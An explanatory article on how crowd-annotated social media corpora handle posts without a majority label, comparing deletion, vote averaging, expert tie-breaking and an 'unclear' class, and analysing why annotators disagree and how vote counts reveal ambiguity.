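# Ambiguous and unlabelled posts in crowd-annotated social media data: how they are found, and what they do to accuracy scores and dataset cleaning

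## What corpora do with posts that no majority could label

Researchers train and test programs that recognise sentiment, hate speech or sarcasm on a corpus, a collection of social media posts that people have labelled by hand. These people, known as annotators, are often paid crowd workers, and several of them may label the same post. The corpus then needs a rule for turning their votes into a gold label, the single label that the published dataset records as correct. The usual rule is a majority vote, but some posts don't get a majority. Corpus builders can delete these posts, settle the tie by arithmetic, ask an expert to decide, or keep them in a category such as "unclear" or "complicated". Dataset papers often describe this choice in only a sentence or two, but it determines whether later users can tell that a post was disputed.

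### Deletion

SemEval is a series of shared tasks in which research teams test their systems on common data. Its tweet sentiment sets began in 2013, and *Developing a Successful SemEval Task in Sentiment Analysis of Twitter*, by Nakov, Rosenthal and colleagues, describes how the first two editions were labelled. Five workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, judged the overall sentiment of each message, and the organisers used the majority label. They discarded messages with tied votes, noting that these were "likely to be controversial cases". To discard fewer messages, they merged "objective" with "neutral", which workers tended to mix up.

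The share of tweets discarded is hard to find. *SemEval-2016 Task 4* (Nakov, Ritter and colleagues, 2019), which describes a later edition, mentions in passing that the old rule had discarded about 50% of the tweets. Kenyon-Dean, Ahmed and colleagues (2018), in *Sentiment Analysis*, surveyed such losses before building their own corpus at McGill University, but missed this figure. They list the 2013–14 data as 17,048 annotated tweets with an unknown number discarded. But 17,048 is the sum of the four published tweet sets (9,728 + 1,654 + 3,813 + 1,853), so it counts only the tweets that were kept. If about half were discarded, workers had read roughly 34,000.

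The survey gives two other rates. For STS-Gold, a tweet corpus from 2013, three people labelled each of 3,000 tweets, and the corpus makers kept only those with a unanimous label, removing 794 tweets (26.5%). The Obama–McCain Debate corpus was published with every vote on all 3,238 tweets, and the filtering is done mostly by later researchers, who remove the 1,087 tweets (33.6%) that fall short of two-thirds agreement. From these rates, Kenyon-Dean and colleagues concluded that disputed tweets can make up over 30% of what annotators labelled. That estimate looks low when the SemEval figure is included.

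A team can also leave unsettled posts out of its analysis but still report them. For *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) had three Mechanical Turk workers label each of 20,148 posts from Twitter and the social network Gab as hateful, offensive or normal. The three workers chose three different labels for 919 posts (4.6%). *HateXplain* lists these as "undecided", 249 from Twitter and 670 from Gab, and omits them from its analysis. The rate on Gab (6.0%) is about twice the rate on Twitter (2.7%).

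Because the raw votes are public, other people can check how often annotators disagreed on posts that have a majority label. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, found that 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts were contested, meaning that the three votes were not unanimous. The training split is four fifths of the 19,229 posts that had a majority, so it seems to exclude the 919 undecided posts, in which case its contested posts must all be 2–1 votes. If the rate holds outside the training split, just over half of the full corpus is contested, and less than a tenth of those contested posts are in the "undecided" category.

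When three annotators each choose one of three labels, a post has no majority label only if they all choose differently. If they split between hateful and offensive and none chooses normal, the vote is 2–1 and the post gets a gold label. Muhumuza and colleagues counted 405 posts with this split among the 950 contested posts in the test set.

### Settling ties by arithmetic

In 2016 the SemEval organisers stopped deleting. They had moved to a five-point scale from highly negative to highly positive, on which they expected less agreement, and they wrote a two-step rule. If three of the five annotators chose the same label, that label stood. Otherwise the organisers turned the labels into the numbers −2 to 2, took the average and rounded it to a whole number. Averages tend to crowd towards neutral, so they moved the rounding points from 0.5 and 1.5 down to 0.4 and 1.4. (Five votes move the average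 in steps of 0.2, so this matters only for a tweet that lands exactly on one of the new points.)

The second step, averaging the votes, set the label for 7,928 of the 20,632 test tweets, or 38%. Of the rest, 2,760 had five identical votes and 9,944 had a majority. Rosenthal, Farra and Nakov (2017) kept the same procedure for the next edition, *SemEval-2017 Task 4*.

Kenyon-Dean and colleagues call this averaging highly problematic. They give the example of a tweet that two annotators find strongly negative, two find strongly positive and one finds neutral. The average is 0, so the gold label is Neutral, even though four of the five annotators did not find the tweet neutral. The label does not distinguish this tweet from one that all five found neutral. On the three-point version of the scale, half of the 2016 test set (10,342 tweets) is labelled Neutral, and we can't tell from the labels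 how many of those tweets had opposing ratings that cancelled out.

The 38% figure overstates the problem, though. Votes of 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0 also have no majority on the five-point scale, but their average of 1.2 gives "weakly positive", which is a fair summary of people who disagree about strength and hardly at all about direction. Averaging is reasonable for that kind of split but bad for opposite votes, and the labels don't distinguish the two.

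The English training data for the three-class task in 2017 pooled all earlier editions into 50,333 tweets. Roughly 30,600 date from 2016, when tied votes were averaged to produce a label, and most of the rest come from years when tied tweets were discarded. A model trained on the pool therefore gets tweets without a majority label from 2016 but almost none from the other years, with no marker to distinguish the two.

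### Calling in experts

*Twitter Job/Employment Corpus* (Liu and Homan, 2017) shows what expert tie-breaking changes, because it reports how often the experts overruled the crowd. Five Mechanical Turk workers answered "Is this tweet about job or employment?" for each tweet, and a unanimous answer became the gold label. Tweets with split votes from the first two rounds went to two people from the local community with experience in employment. Those two agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80 (a measure of agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect).

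When the crowd split 4–1, the experts reversed the majority label on only 16 of 961 tweets. When it split 3–2, they reversed 17 of 202 "job-related" labels but 57 of 108 "not job-related" labels. One tweet in the last group called being a mother "the hardest but most rewarding job". Whether that counts as a tweet about a job depends on how the corpus defines "job", and the workers had only a one-line question to guide them. An expert can supply the missing definition, which usefully makes the labels consistent, but this doesn't mean that workers who read the tweet differently were careless.

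The experts' labels covered 1,271 of the 1,402 contested tweets from those rounds, and the other 131 were left out of the training set. Liu and Homan then ran another round of crowd labelling on tweets they found by searching for words such as "career" and "hustle". Many of these tweets were about athletes. Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure of agreement, averaged 0.42 in this round, compared with 0.62 and 0.81 in the earlier ones. This time they used no experts and kept only the tweets with unanimous labels, which by their counts removed 1,137 of 1,999, or 57%.

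The published file records none of this. Each record has a tweet ID, plus one human label and one machine label each for the topic and the type of account. A tweet that five workers agreed on therefore looks the same as one on which two experts overruled three of the workers.

### An "unclear" box, and gold labels from a minority

GoEmotions, a corpus of 58,009 English Reddit comments, is an instructive example of how a counting rule handles difficult posts. Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) asked raters, all native English speakers from India, which emotions the writer of each comment expressed. Raters could pick several labels from a list of 27 emotions plus Neutral. Three people rated each comment, and two more joined if no two of the three shared a label.

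Raters in doubt had two options. They could tick a checkbox for particularly difficult comments, which allowed them to select no emotion. Raters marked 1.6% this way. They could also choose Neutral, as the instructions told them to do if they weren't certain of any emotion. Neutral accounts for 26% of all labels, and it doesn't distinguish comments that express nothing in particular from comments whose emotion a rater couldn't identify.

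The checkbox, at 1.6%, caught very little of the disagreement among raters. At least two raters shared a label on 54,263 comments (94%), but at least three did so on only 17,763 (31%). In *Agree not to Disagree*, the software developer koaning applied the strictest standard to the raw file and found that all raters of a comment chose the same set of emotions on 7,914 comments (13.6%). That standard is harsh, since a single rater who adds a second emotion breaks it.

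For their models, Demszky and colleagues kept only the labels that at least two raters had chosen, and dropped the roughly 3,700 comments that had no such label. They still released all 58,009 comments with every rater's choices, and wrote that they saw particular value in the comments without agreement.

The two-vote rule can give a post a gold label that most of its raters did not choose. In *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, Kucharski points to the comment "Good because I've been waiting since September!" Of its five raters, one chose excitement and joy, another approval and relief, a third admiration, a fourth gratitude, and the last approval and desire. Approval became the gold label because it was the only one with two votes.

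This happens because the rule requires a fixed number of votes, not a share of them. Two votes are a majority among three raters but not among five, and a comment only gets five raters if the first three chose no label in common. The required share therefore drops from 67% to 40% for comments that have already proved difficult. If each rater independently has a 30% chance of choosing a given label, that label gets at least two votes 22% of the time among three raters and 47% of the time among five.

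The published totals allow a rough estimate of how many comments this could affect. koaning counts 211,225 ratings in the raw file. If every comment had exactly three or five raters, about 18,600 comments, or 32%, must have had five. About 3,700 of these still had no shared label at the end, which leaves close to 14,900, a quarter of the corpus, that got their gold label only because of the extra raters. A label on these comments can have at most three votes out of five, and on some unknown share of them it has only two, as with the September comment.

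Individual raters match such a consensus poorly. Kucharski scored each rater against the gold labels and found that the GoEmotions team's language model beat 87% of the raters, though its F1 score was only 0.46 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). The model had learned from labels produced by the two-vote rule, and the test measured how well it reproduced them, so the result doesn't show that the model is skilled at reading emotion.

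Later users can misdescribe the filter even when the corpus's creators disclosed it. *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection* (Alvarez-Gonzalez, Kaltenbrunner and Gómez, 2021) describes GoEmotions as 58,009 comments and says that it keeps only those on which two or more raters agreed. But 58,009 is the size of the full release, and the agreement condition applies only to the smaller set for modelling.

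### A class of its own: the McGill corpus

Kenyon-Dean and colleagues studied what would happen if no annotated tweets were discarded. They collected 7,026 English tweets, most of them about sports, food, media or consumer technology, and left out tweets with links or images. Workers on the crowdsourcing platform CrowdFlower first decided whether a tweet expressed any sentiment, and if so, whether it was positive, negative or "complicated". The instructions recommended "complicated" for sentiment that was ambiguous, mixed or open to both readings. To take part, workers had to answer eight of ten test questions correctly, then maintain at least 80% accuracy on hidden ones. Each tweet received five votes from a pool of 181 workers.

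All five annotators agreed on 2,415 tweets (34.4%), four of five on 2,090 (29.7%) and three of five on 1,968 (28.0%). The other 553 (7.9%) had no majority and would have been lost if the team had required one. Requiring four votes would have removed 35.9% of the tweets, and requiring unanimity, as STS-Gold did, would have removed almost two thirds. These stricter thresholds would also have removed a smaller share of the objective tweets than of the others, because people agree most easily that a tweet is objective. "Objective" was the label on 78% of the unanimous tweets but only half of those with three votes.

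Annotators rarely chose the new option. It won a majority on 62 tweets (0.9%) and all five votes on only one, in which the writer complained that an iPhone was too big and hard to use but said they liked it anyway. Most tweets that split the annotators did not express conflicting opinions like this. For example, "i am really missing the food my family makes rn" got two votes for positive, two for negative and one for objective. Similarly, STS-Gold lost 794 tweets to disagreement, while its annotators unanimously labelled only four as "other".

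One explanation is that annotators often don't notice the ambiguity, because each finds the tweet clear enough but reads it differently. The set-up may also have discouraged them from choosing "complicated". When the team tried "complicated" tweets as test questions, good annotators protested, so the final test contained none, and choosing that label never helped anyone pass. The counts aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

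The team ran two experiments with a logistic regression classifier, a simple statistical model that uses word features. In the first, they followed standard practice and removed the 615 tweets that were disputed or had a "complicated" majority. They trained the classifier on the rest and scored it separately at each level of agreement, using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the classes. It scored 0.803 on unanimous tweets, 0.680 on tweets with four votes and 0.533 on tweets with three. Training only on tweets of the matching level gave slightly lower scores at every level (0.793, 0.652 and 0.491), but this also changed the amount of training data.

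Kenyon-Dean and colleagues conclude from the falling scores that low-agreement tweets are different in kind and that the annotators are not to blame. This is probably right, but careless annotators would also lower the scores, because a 3–2 majority is wrong more often than a 5–0 one and the classifier is then marked against wrong answers. Suppose that every vote is independently wrong one time in five, a pessimistic rate suggested by the 80% threshold, and that there are two equally common labels. The majority is then wrong on 20% of the 3–2 tweets, 1.5% of the 4–1 tweets and 0.1% of the unanimous ones. Errors at this rate could explain much of the poor score at three votes but almost none of the twelve-point fall between five votes and four, so that fall is the better evidence for the conclusion. Annotators may well make more mistakes on low-agreement tweets than on test questions, but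 that would itself mean the tweets are different.

Muhumuza and colleagues trained BERT, a neural language model, on HateXplain's majority labels. It was 80% accurate on posts the annotators agreed on and 58% accurate on contested ones, so the gap doesn't seem to come from using an old classifier.

In the second experiment, the McGill team put the 615 tweets back as a fourth class, "complicated". Macro-F1 dropped from 0.669 to 0.512. Most of the drop came from the new class, on which the classifier scored 0.163. It found 14% of the "complicated" tweets, and one in five of its "complicated" predictions was correct. The three original classes averaged 0.629, about 0.04 lower than without the disputed tweets.

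This result is discouraging for anyone hoping to train a detector this way, and the make-up of the class is one likely reason. For nine tenths of its tweets, annotators could not agree on any label, including "complicated", and the rest express plainly mixed feelings. The two groups have little in common as text. The experiment also used 615 examples and word features, so it wasn't a strong test of whether better models could detect the class. The data is the more lasting contribution, because the team released all five votes on every tweet, which lets users undo the fourth class if they dislike it.

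### The rules side by side

| Corpus | Votes per post | What happens to an unsettled post | Share affected | What a later user gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval tweets, 2013–15 | 5 | Deletion | About 50% | Surviving tweets with one label |
| STS-Gold | 3 | Deletion unless unanimous | 26.5% | Surviving tweets with one label |
| Obama–McCain Debate | 3 | Stays in; later users often filter it | 33.6% below two-thirds agreement | All votes |
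| SemEval tweets, 2016 test set | 5 | Average of the votes, rounded | 38% | One label per tweet |
| Twitter job corpus, rounds 1 and 2 | 5 | Two experts decide | 1,402 tweets without unanimity | One human label per tweet |
| Twitter job corpus, last round | 5 | Deletion unless unanimous | 57% | Surviving tweets with one human label |
| HateXplain | 3 | "Undecided", outside the analysis | 4.6% | All votes |
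| GoEmotions | 3 or 5 | Outside the modelling set if no label has two votes | 6.5% | All votes, plus a filtered set |
| McGill corpus | 5 | Joins the class "complicated" | 7.9% without a majority | All votes |

The shares in the table depend on the number of votes and labels as well as on how ambiguous the posts are, so they don't rank the corpora by ambiguity. If a post's readers divide evenly among three labels, three annotators will all disagree, which is HateXplain's rule for counting a post as unsettled, 22% of the time, while five annotators will fail to produce a majority 37% of the time. If readers divide evenly between two labels and nobody considers a third, an odd number of votes always yields a majority, so the post never counts as unsettled. Under a unanimity rule, adding annotators increases the losses even among fairly clear posts. When nine in ten readers would give a tweet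 the same label, three votes are unanimous 73% of the time and five votes only 59%.

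## Why some posts cannot be labelled from their text

A corpus builder can count votes without knowing why annotators disagreed, but resolving a disputed label requires knowing the cause, because the remedy depends on it. Annotators work from the text, whatever else the task shows them, and a codebook, the written instructions that define the categories. If researchers suspect that one of these is incomplete, they can add what is missing and see whether the labels change.

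### The missing thread or event

One tweet discussed in *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (2021) reads "Those damn victims...they're the worst!" On its own it looks like contempt for victims, but as a reply to someone complaining about victim-blaming, it would be a joke mocking people who blame victims.

To find out how often the thread matters, the researchers had crowd workers label the same tweets twice, about three months apart, once with the tweet alone and once with the earlier messages in its thread. *Graphically Speaking* (2025), which reviews such experiments, reports that workers labelled 18% of the 8,000 tweets abusive without the thread and 10% with it. At least 640 tweets therefore changed label, and more did if some went from not abusive to abusive. Among tweets with more than five earlier messages, workers labelled 6% abusive.

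Swearing explains much of the difference. Profanity and the "abusive" label had a phi coefficient (a correlation for yes/no variables) of 0.77 when workers saw the tweet alone and 0.39 when they saw the thread. Without the thread, workers seem to have treated swearing as a sign of abuse.

A smaller 2020 experiment by Pavlopoulos and colleagues found a shift in the opposite direction. *Graphically Speaking* reports that annotators labelled 250 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles, with and without the title and the previous comment. About 5% of the labels changed, mostly from non-toxic to toxic. That is only a dozen or so comments, from a different kind of site and with much less context, so the two results don't contradict each other. With context, swearing can turn out to be banter and a polite reply can turn out to be an insult, so a corpus builder can't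 correct for missing threads by shifting all the labels in one direction.

Sometimes an annotator needs to know about an event in the news. Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Natural Language Understanding*, rechecked a corpus of tweets labelled for stance, meaning whether the writer is for or against a given target. Many tweets with the hashtag #repealthe8th were labelled "against" the legalisation of abortion. But the hashtag refers to the Eighth Amendment to the Irish Constitution, which restricted abortion, so people who wanted to repeal it were in favour of legalisation. These tweets are mislabelled rather than ambiguous, because anyone who looks up the hashtag can label them correctly.

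### What the author meant

The tweet "Thank @user for being so entertaining at the Edinburgh signings!" is sarcastic, though it looks like a fan's thanks. Its writer explained that an author had embarrassed them at a book signing, in front of a large audience, by doubting that they had a flight to Singapore to catch. Only the writer or someone who was there could know this, so a search engine wouldn't help an annotator label the tweet.

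For *iSarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy (2019) collected this tweet by asking Twitter users for one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets of their own. Users had to explain why the sarcastic tweet was sarcastic and rephrase it literally, and a linguist discarded tweets whose explanations made no sense. This left 777 sarcastic and 3,707 non-sarcastic tweets. Three outside annotators then labelled each tweet in the test set, and their majority label matched the writers' labels with an F1 score of 0.616. They did better than calling every tweet sarcastic, which would score about 0.30 at that ratio of classes, but they still mislabelled many tweets.

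Oprea and Magdy found a similar gap in an older corpus, whose makers had gathered tweets tagged #sarcasm or #sarcastic and removed the tags before annotators saw them. Of the 831 tagged tweets still online, annotators had labelled 486 (58%) as not sarcastic. This figure probably overstates how much sarcasm they missed, because some people use the tag to talk about sarcasm ("#sarcasm annoys me!"). But writers have little reason to add the tag when their words already make the sarcasm obvious.

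In both cases, the outsiders did not know the writer's intention, but they may also have lacked the conversation. The Conversational Sarcasm Corpus separates these two problems. For *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!*, Jang and Frassinelli (2024) wrote 72 short situations involving an imagined friend or colleague called Steve. They had 188 people type replies to him, and only afterwards asked them to rate their own replies from 1 (not at all sarcastic) to 6 (completely). Another 872 people read the same situations and rated the replies, with four to six observers per reply. The conversations were invented, not taken from social media, but the observers knew everything the speakers had been told.

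Speakers rated 2,210 of roughly 7,000 replies as sarcastic, and observers rated 2,398 that way. The totals are close, but the two groups often chose different replies. *The Difficult Case of Intended and Perceived Sarcasm* (Jang and Frassinelli, 2025) gives two extreme cases. When Steve asks about the plan for a date, one speaker answers, "We're going for Malaysian and then a gig." The speaker rated this 6 for sarcasm and an observer rated it 1. When Steve explains yet again how people eat in Japan, another speaker says, "That's cool to hear!" The speaker rated this 1 and an observer rated it 6. The speaker's rating of the dinner reply could be a slip, since it's hard to see what the sarcasm would be, but it could also reflect a private joke, and the data don't show which.

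The observers also disagreed with each other. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), was 0.46 in the first round of collection and 0.56 in the second. Even a plain "hi" in answer to Steve's "hi!" got ratings of 1, 1, 2 and 3, in an example from *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025), which describes a shared task on annotator disagreement.

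Speakers and observers had also rated how annoyed the speaker was. Jang and Frassinelli (2025) found that when a speaker was both annoyed and sarcastic, or neither, observers who judged the annoyance correctly tended to judge the sarcasm correctly too. Judging the annoyance correctly did not help when the speaker was only sarcastic or only annoyed. An observer can therefore have access to the whole conversation, know how the speaker felt, and still misjudge what they meant.

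In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 123 American social media users submitted 729 of their own posts and labelled them with the GoEmotions categories. Six outsiders and five language models then labelled the same posts. Agreement between either group and the writers, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion. One badly matched post was "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove", which its writer had labelled with love, excitement and optimism. Many others came from Reddit discussions that the annotators couldn't see. Some badly matched posts had plainly emotional wording, but their writers had chosen Neutral.

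Outsiders who shared the author's age group, gender and race did slightly better than other outsiders, with an average F1 score of 0.32 against 0.28. The models scored 0.40. The models and the matched outsiders both had a precision of 0.38, so the emotions they named were right about equally often. The models scored higher because they had better recall, the share of the authors' emotions that they found (0.50 against 0.29). Voting may explain some of this difference, because an emotion counted only if two of three people picked it from a long list, and the models tended to agree with each other more than people did.

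Writers' labels for their own posts may also be wrong. They were labelling posts up to a year old, and Li and colleagues kept some of these labels that looked spurious because nobody can check what a person felt. Whose reading a corpus needs also depends on its use. Oprea and Magdy point out that opinion mining depends on what the writer intended, while for hate speech the readings of different audiences matter too. A writer can settle whether a post was meant as sarcasm, but not whether it was offensive.

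### An unclear target

The writer of "Glad to see Hillary's lies being exposed" is pleased about the exposure, condemns the lies and probably dislikes Hillary Clinton. Mohammad uses this sentence in *A Practical Guide to Sentiment Annotation* to show that an annotator has to pick a target before picking a sentiment. Two annotators who agree on everything the writer thinks can still label the post differently because they picked different targets.

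Asking annotators to name the target separately would show when they disagree because they have different targets in mind. In one of Mohammad's two proposed questionnaires, annotators first judge the speaker's emotional state, then copy out the main target of the opinion, then judge the speaker's attitude towards it, and finally judge how most people see it. If annotators disagree about the post's overall sentiment but agree once they have named the same target, the disagreement came from the choice of target. The extra questions make the task harder. Mohammad expects that crowd workers may struggle to keep them apart, and the target may not appear in the text at all.

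The stance corpus rechecked by Xiao and colleagues names the target in advance, but a tweet's stance can still be unclear. One tweet, originally labelled "favor" for the target "Climate Change is a Real Concern", compares Al Gore's electricity use with that of an average American house. The writer could be accusing Gore of hypocrisy while sharing his worries, or dismissing both Gore and his worries. Xiao and colleagues looked at two more tweets from the same account to decide. One mocked people at a climate event for having money in green industry, and the team changed the label to "against".

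They applied this method to 491 stance tweets and 120 tweets from a SemEval sentiment set. Three annotators, all from the research team, read each tweet alongside two others by the same person, usually on the same topic and from within about two years. If one tweet showed a clear view and the other two didn't, the clear one decided the label. This assumes people's views stay stable for that long, so the team left out the targets Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. The annotators revised 156 of the stance labels (32%) and 28 of the sentiment labels (23%).

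Xiao and colleagues call all of these label errors, but that seems true of only some. One tweet quotes "Feminism is a hate group!!" and attributes the line to an "anti fem Twitter user" who only harasses people. The original label was "against" feminism, but a careful reader can see from the tweet alone that the writer is mocking the quotation. An annotator who saw only the Gore tweet, however, had no way to know. In another case, all three annotators agreed that the original tweet neither mentioned abortion nor gave any clue about it, but they labelled it "against" legalisation because of the other two tweets. That label describes the person who wrote the tweet, and an annotator asked about the tweet itself would have been right to answer "none".

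Extra posts don't always resolve the doubt, either. For a tweet about Amazon's Prime Day, the two added tweets were also news headlines with links. The annotators changed the label from negative to positive because all three mentioned good deals, but an account that shares headlines may not be expressing any sentiment.

Language models also did much better with the extra tweets. Measured against the revised stance labels, GPT-4o was 69% accurate when given only the original tweet and 92% accurate when given all three. Part of this gap arises because the annotators had used all three tweets to produce the labels.

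### The border between two categories

Xiao and colleagues also tried their method on HateXplain, whose labels are hateful, offensive and normal. They chose 76 tweets on which the original three annotators had split, and revised 37 of the labels (49%). These tweets were close calls, so new annotators choosing at random between two disputed labels would also have changed about half.

Author history helped less with hate speech than with stance or sentiment. Working independently with the extra tweets from each author, the three annotators reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.68 on stance, 0.71 on sentiment and 0.52 on hate speech. GPT-4o matched the revised hate speech labels on 48 of the 76 tweets without the extra tweets and on 50 with them.

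In one of the tweets, the writer uses a racial slur to say that an event is for Black people only. Another tweet from the same account refers to "we as a black community". Under the team's definitions, this mostly rules out hate speech, because the writer is using the word about their own group. But the definitions also count a post as offensive if some members of the group object to the word even among themselves. Members disagree about this, so knowing who wrote the tweet still leaves a choice between offensive and normal.

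We can recognise a border case by asking annotators to describe the post. If they agree on who is speaking, about whom and with what intention, but still choose different labels, the problem is the categories. We can also check whether merging the categories removes the disagreement. If we treated hateful and offensive as one label, the 405 HateXplain test posts that split only between those two would become unanimous. The distinction may still be worth keeping, for example if a platform removes hateful posts but only hides offensive ones.

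Where readers draw the border between labels can also depend on who they are. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) describes a corpus of posts that annotators are likely to read differently depending on their background. The corpus excludes posts that would divide people only because the wording is vague. Annotators rate each post's harm on a five-point scale, explain their rating in at least 50 words, and say how relevant their identity or experience felt. The explanations should help show whether people understood a post differently or understood it alike but judged it differently, which a list of votes can't show.

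### A codebook with no rule for the case

"The war has created millions of refugees" clearly reports something terrible but expresses no feeling about it. If the codebook only asks whether a post is positive, negative or neutral, annotators have to decide whether bad news counts as negative. Mohammad lists several cases that such a codebook leaves unclear. A prayer for people displaced by war expresses a kind wish about a bad situation. "Why do we have to quibble every time?" is a complaint phrased as a question. A retweet may or may not mean that the person agrees with the post.

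A line or two in the codebook can settle how to label many of these cases. In Mohammad's shorter questionnaire, annotators choose what kind of language the speaker is using, with separate options for mockery and for a mixture of positive and negative. The prayer then counts as positive and the complaint as negative.

The best measurement of how much a clearer codebook can improve agreement between annotators comes from political texts, not social media. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) independently labelled 100 texts from an international relations study according to whether each concerned an adversary's domestic politics. Their first codebook was a standard template filled in from the study's published description. They then wrote a new one with clearer definitions, explicit rules for inclusion and exclusion, and guidance for mixed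 cases, and relabelled the texts. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from about 0.27 to 0.64.

The new codebook cut the number of texts that split the coders by about half or more, from 54 of the 100 to at most about 27. Under the first codebook, pairs of coders disagreed 36% of the time. With three coders and two labels, a text that isn't unanimous always produces two disagreeing pairs out of three, so 54 texts must have split the coders. Under the new codebook, alpha was 0.64. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so coders disagreed 36% as often as chance would predict. For two labels, chance disagreement is at most about one half, so pairs disagreed at most about 18% of the time, which corresponds to no more than about 27 split texts.

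The new rules may not explain all of the improvement in agreement between the coders. The coders wrote the rules themselves and were labelling texts they had already seen, so they may have shared an understanding that the rules didn't spell out. The 13 language models provide a partial check, because they had only the written rules. Most of the recent models agreed more with the human coders under the new rules, and several reached between 0.54 and 0.64. This supports the idea that the rules helped, although the models' agreement with the humans could also have risen simply because the humans had become more consistent.

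Two of the smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the new codebook. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that weaker models may have trouble applying longer, more complex instructions. Mohammad similarly warns that people may not understand detailed instructions, or may not care to. A clearer codebook can therefore still produce worse labels from some annotators.

### Whether any post is ambiguous in itself

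In all these cases, whether a post is ambiguous depends on the evidence and codebook the annotator has. The Gore tweet has more than one defensible label if the annotator sees only its text, but arguably only one if they can also read the writer's other tweets. The refugee sentence has two defensible labels under a codebook that just says "positive, negative or neutral", but adding a rule for bad news would leave only one.

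Evidence and rules settle a post's label in different ways, though. When a writer explains that a tweet was sarcastic, we learn something that was already true when the annotators voted. We learn nothing about the post from a codebook rule that bad news counts as negative, because the rule is a decision that the codebook's author could reasonably have made the other way.

One could object that posts only seem ambiguous because the work is incomplete, and that every post would get a single label given enough context and a detailed enough codebook. *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) notes a similar criticism about uncertainty in general, that uncertainty which once seemed irreducible has sometimes turned out to come from factors then unknown.

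Chen and Zhang tested two remedies on toxicity ratings of online comments, using a rating method that separated each rater's own uncertainty from disagreement between raters. They added context to the comments that left individual raters unsure. For comments that divided raters, they had people discuss the case and write new guidelines. Context reduced individual uncertainty by 25.7% among the tenth of comments with the most uncertainty, and the new guidelines reduced disagreement by 11.2% among the tenth with the most disagreement. Most of the uncertainty and disagreement remained. When they gave context for all the comments, disagreement between raters rose by 3.54%, perhaps because context gives people more to disagree about.

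Some disagreement also remained in the other experiments. Xiao and colleagues gave their annotators both author history and written guidelines, but the annotators still had to discuss some posts and look up more about the users before they could agree. With Nakamura and colleagues' revised codebook, alpha was still well below 1. These results do not prove that a post would stay split forever, since researchers could always add another tweet or another rule. In practice, though, annotators get a limited number of each, and many posts stay split even under good conditions.

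Other posts would stay ambiguous even with more evidence. A person can be happy and sad about the same event, or post something without having decided how serious they are. If members of a group disagree about whether a word is offensive, knowing everything about the writer won't make them agree. Annotators can always label such posts by following a rule in a codebook, but the label then depends on that rule, and an equally sensible codebook could lead to a different label.

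### When a stricter rule measures the wrong thing

High agreement alone doesn't show that a codebook is good, because rules can always force coders to agree. Nakamura and colleagues describe a tension between reliability (different coders get the same result) and validity (the result captures the intended concept). Counting a keyword, for example, is perfectly reliable but usually a poor measure of anything complicated. They also warn that telling coders to mark every unclear case as "no" may raise agreement while making the labels less valid.

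The tweets about victims and swearing show how this could happen with abuse. Suppose a codebook said that a tweet is abusive if it contains a swear word. Annotators would agree almost perfectly, but their labels would identify swearing rather than abuse. The labels would fit fairly well with those of workers who saw each tweet alone, where the correlation with profanity was 0.77, but the correlation would drop to 0.39 for workers who had read the thread.

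Mohammad's shorter questionnaire openly makes a milder trade of this sort by asking about the speaker's language. When Finland beat Russia at ice hockey in the 2014 Winter Olympics, people around the world mostly tweeted that Russia had lost to Finland, because Russia was the host and had a strong team. Annotators can easily agree that "lost" is negative language. But few of those people were criticising the Russian team, so a researcher who wanted to know what they thought of it would need a different question and should expect less agreement on the answers.

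## What annotators' votes reveal about ambiguity

When a corpus includes every vote, researchers can score how much annotators disagreed about each post. The two usual scores are calculated from p, the share of annotators who chose each label. Vote entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, summed over all labels. Gini impurity is 1 − Σ p², also summed over all labels, which for two labels equals 2p(1 − p). Both scores are 0 when everyone agrees. When two labels split the votes evenly, entropy is 1 and Gini impurity is 0.5.

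With few votes, these scores can take only a few values, so their decimals overstate their precision. Three votes on two labels can only be unanimous, which scores 0, or split 2–1, which gives an entropy of 0.92 and a Gini impurity of 0.44, both close to the maximum. Five votes can also split 4–1, which gives 0.72 and 0.32, or 3–2, which gives 0.97 and 0.48.

Gini impurity is also too low on average. With n votes per post, it averages (n − 1)/n of the value we would get by asking every possible reader, so it is a third too low with three votes and a fifth too low with five. Multiplying by n/(n − 1) corrects the average for a whole corpus, which helps when comparing corpora with different numbers of votes per post, but it doesn't make any single post's score more reliable.

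### How little three votes show

If a post would divide all its possible readers 50/50 between two labels, three annotators drawn at random will still vote unanimously a quarter of the time, one time in eight for each label. If a post would divide readers 90/10, the vote will be unanimous 73% of the time (0.9³ + 0.1³), and the post will look contested the other 27% of the time.

In a corpus of 1,000 posts, of which 200 are of the first kind and 800 of the second, we would expect these votes:

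| How readers divide | Posts | Unanimous | Split 2–1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 200 | 50 | 150 |
| 90/10 | 800 | 584 | 216 |
| All posts | 1,000 | 634 | 366 |

Only 150 of the 366 contested posts (41%) really divide readers evenly. Treating every contested post as ambiguous would be wrong for most of them, and would miss another 50 posts that divide readers evenly but received unanimous votes.

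Five votes help only if we consider how the votes split. If we still count every post without a unanimous vote, the share of counted posts that are evenly divided falls to 36%, because extra votes make a dissenting vote more likely on the 90/10 posts. If we count only posts with 3–2 votes, the share rises to 66%, but we find just 125 of the 200 evenly divided posts. With twenty votes, counting only posts with at least six votes for the less popular label would find about 192 of the 200 and wrongly include about nine others. Social media corpora rarely have that many votes per post. MultiPICo, a corpus of Twitter and Reddit replies labelled for irony in nine languages, averages about five annotators per reply, as Leonardelli and colleagues report.

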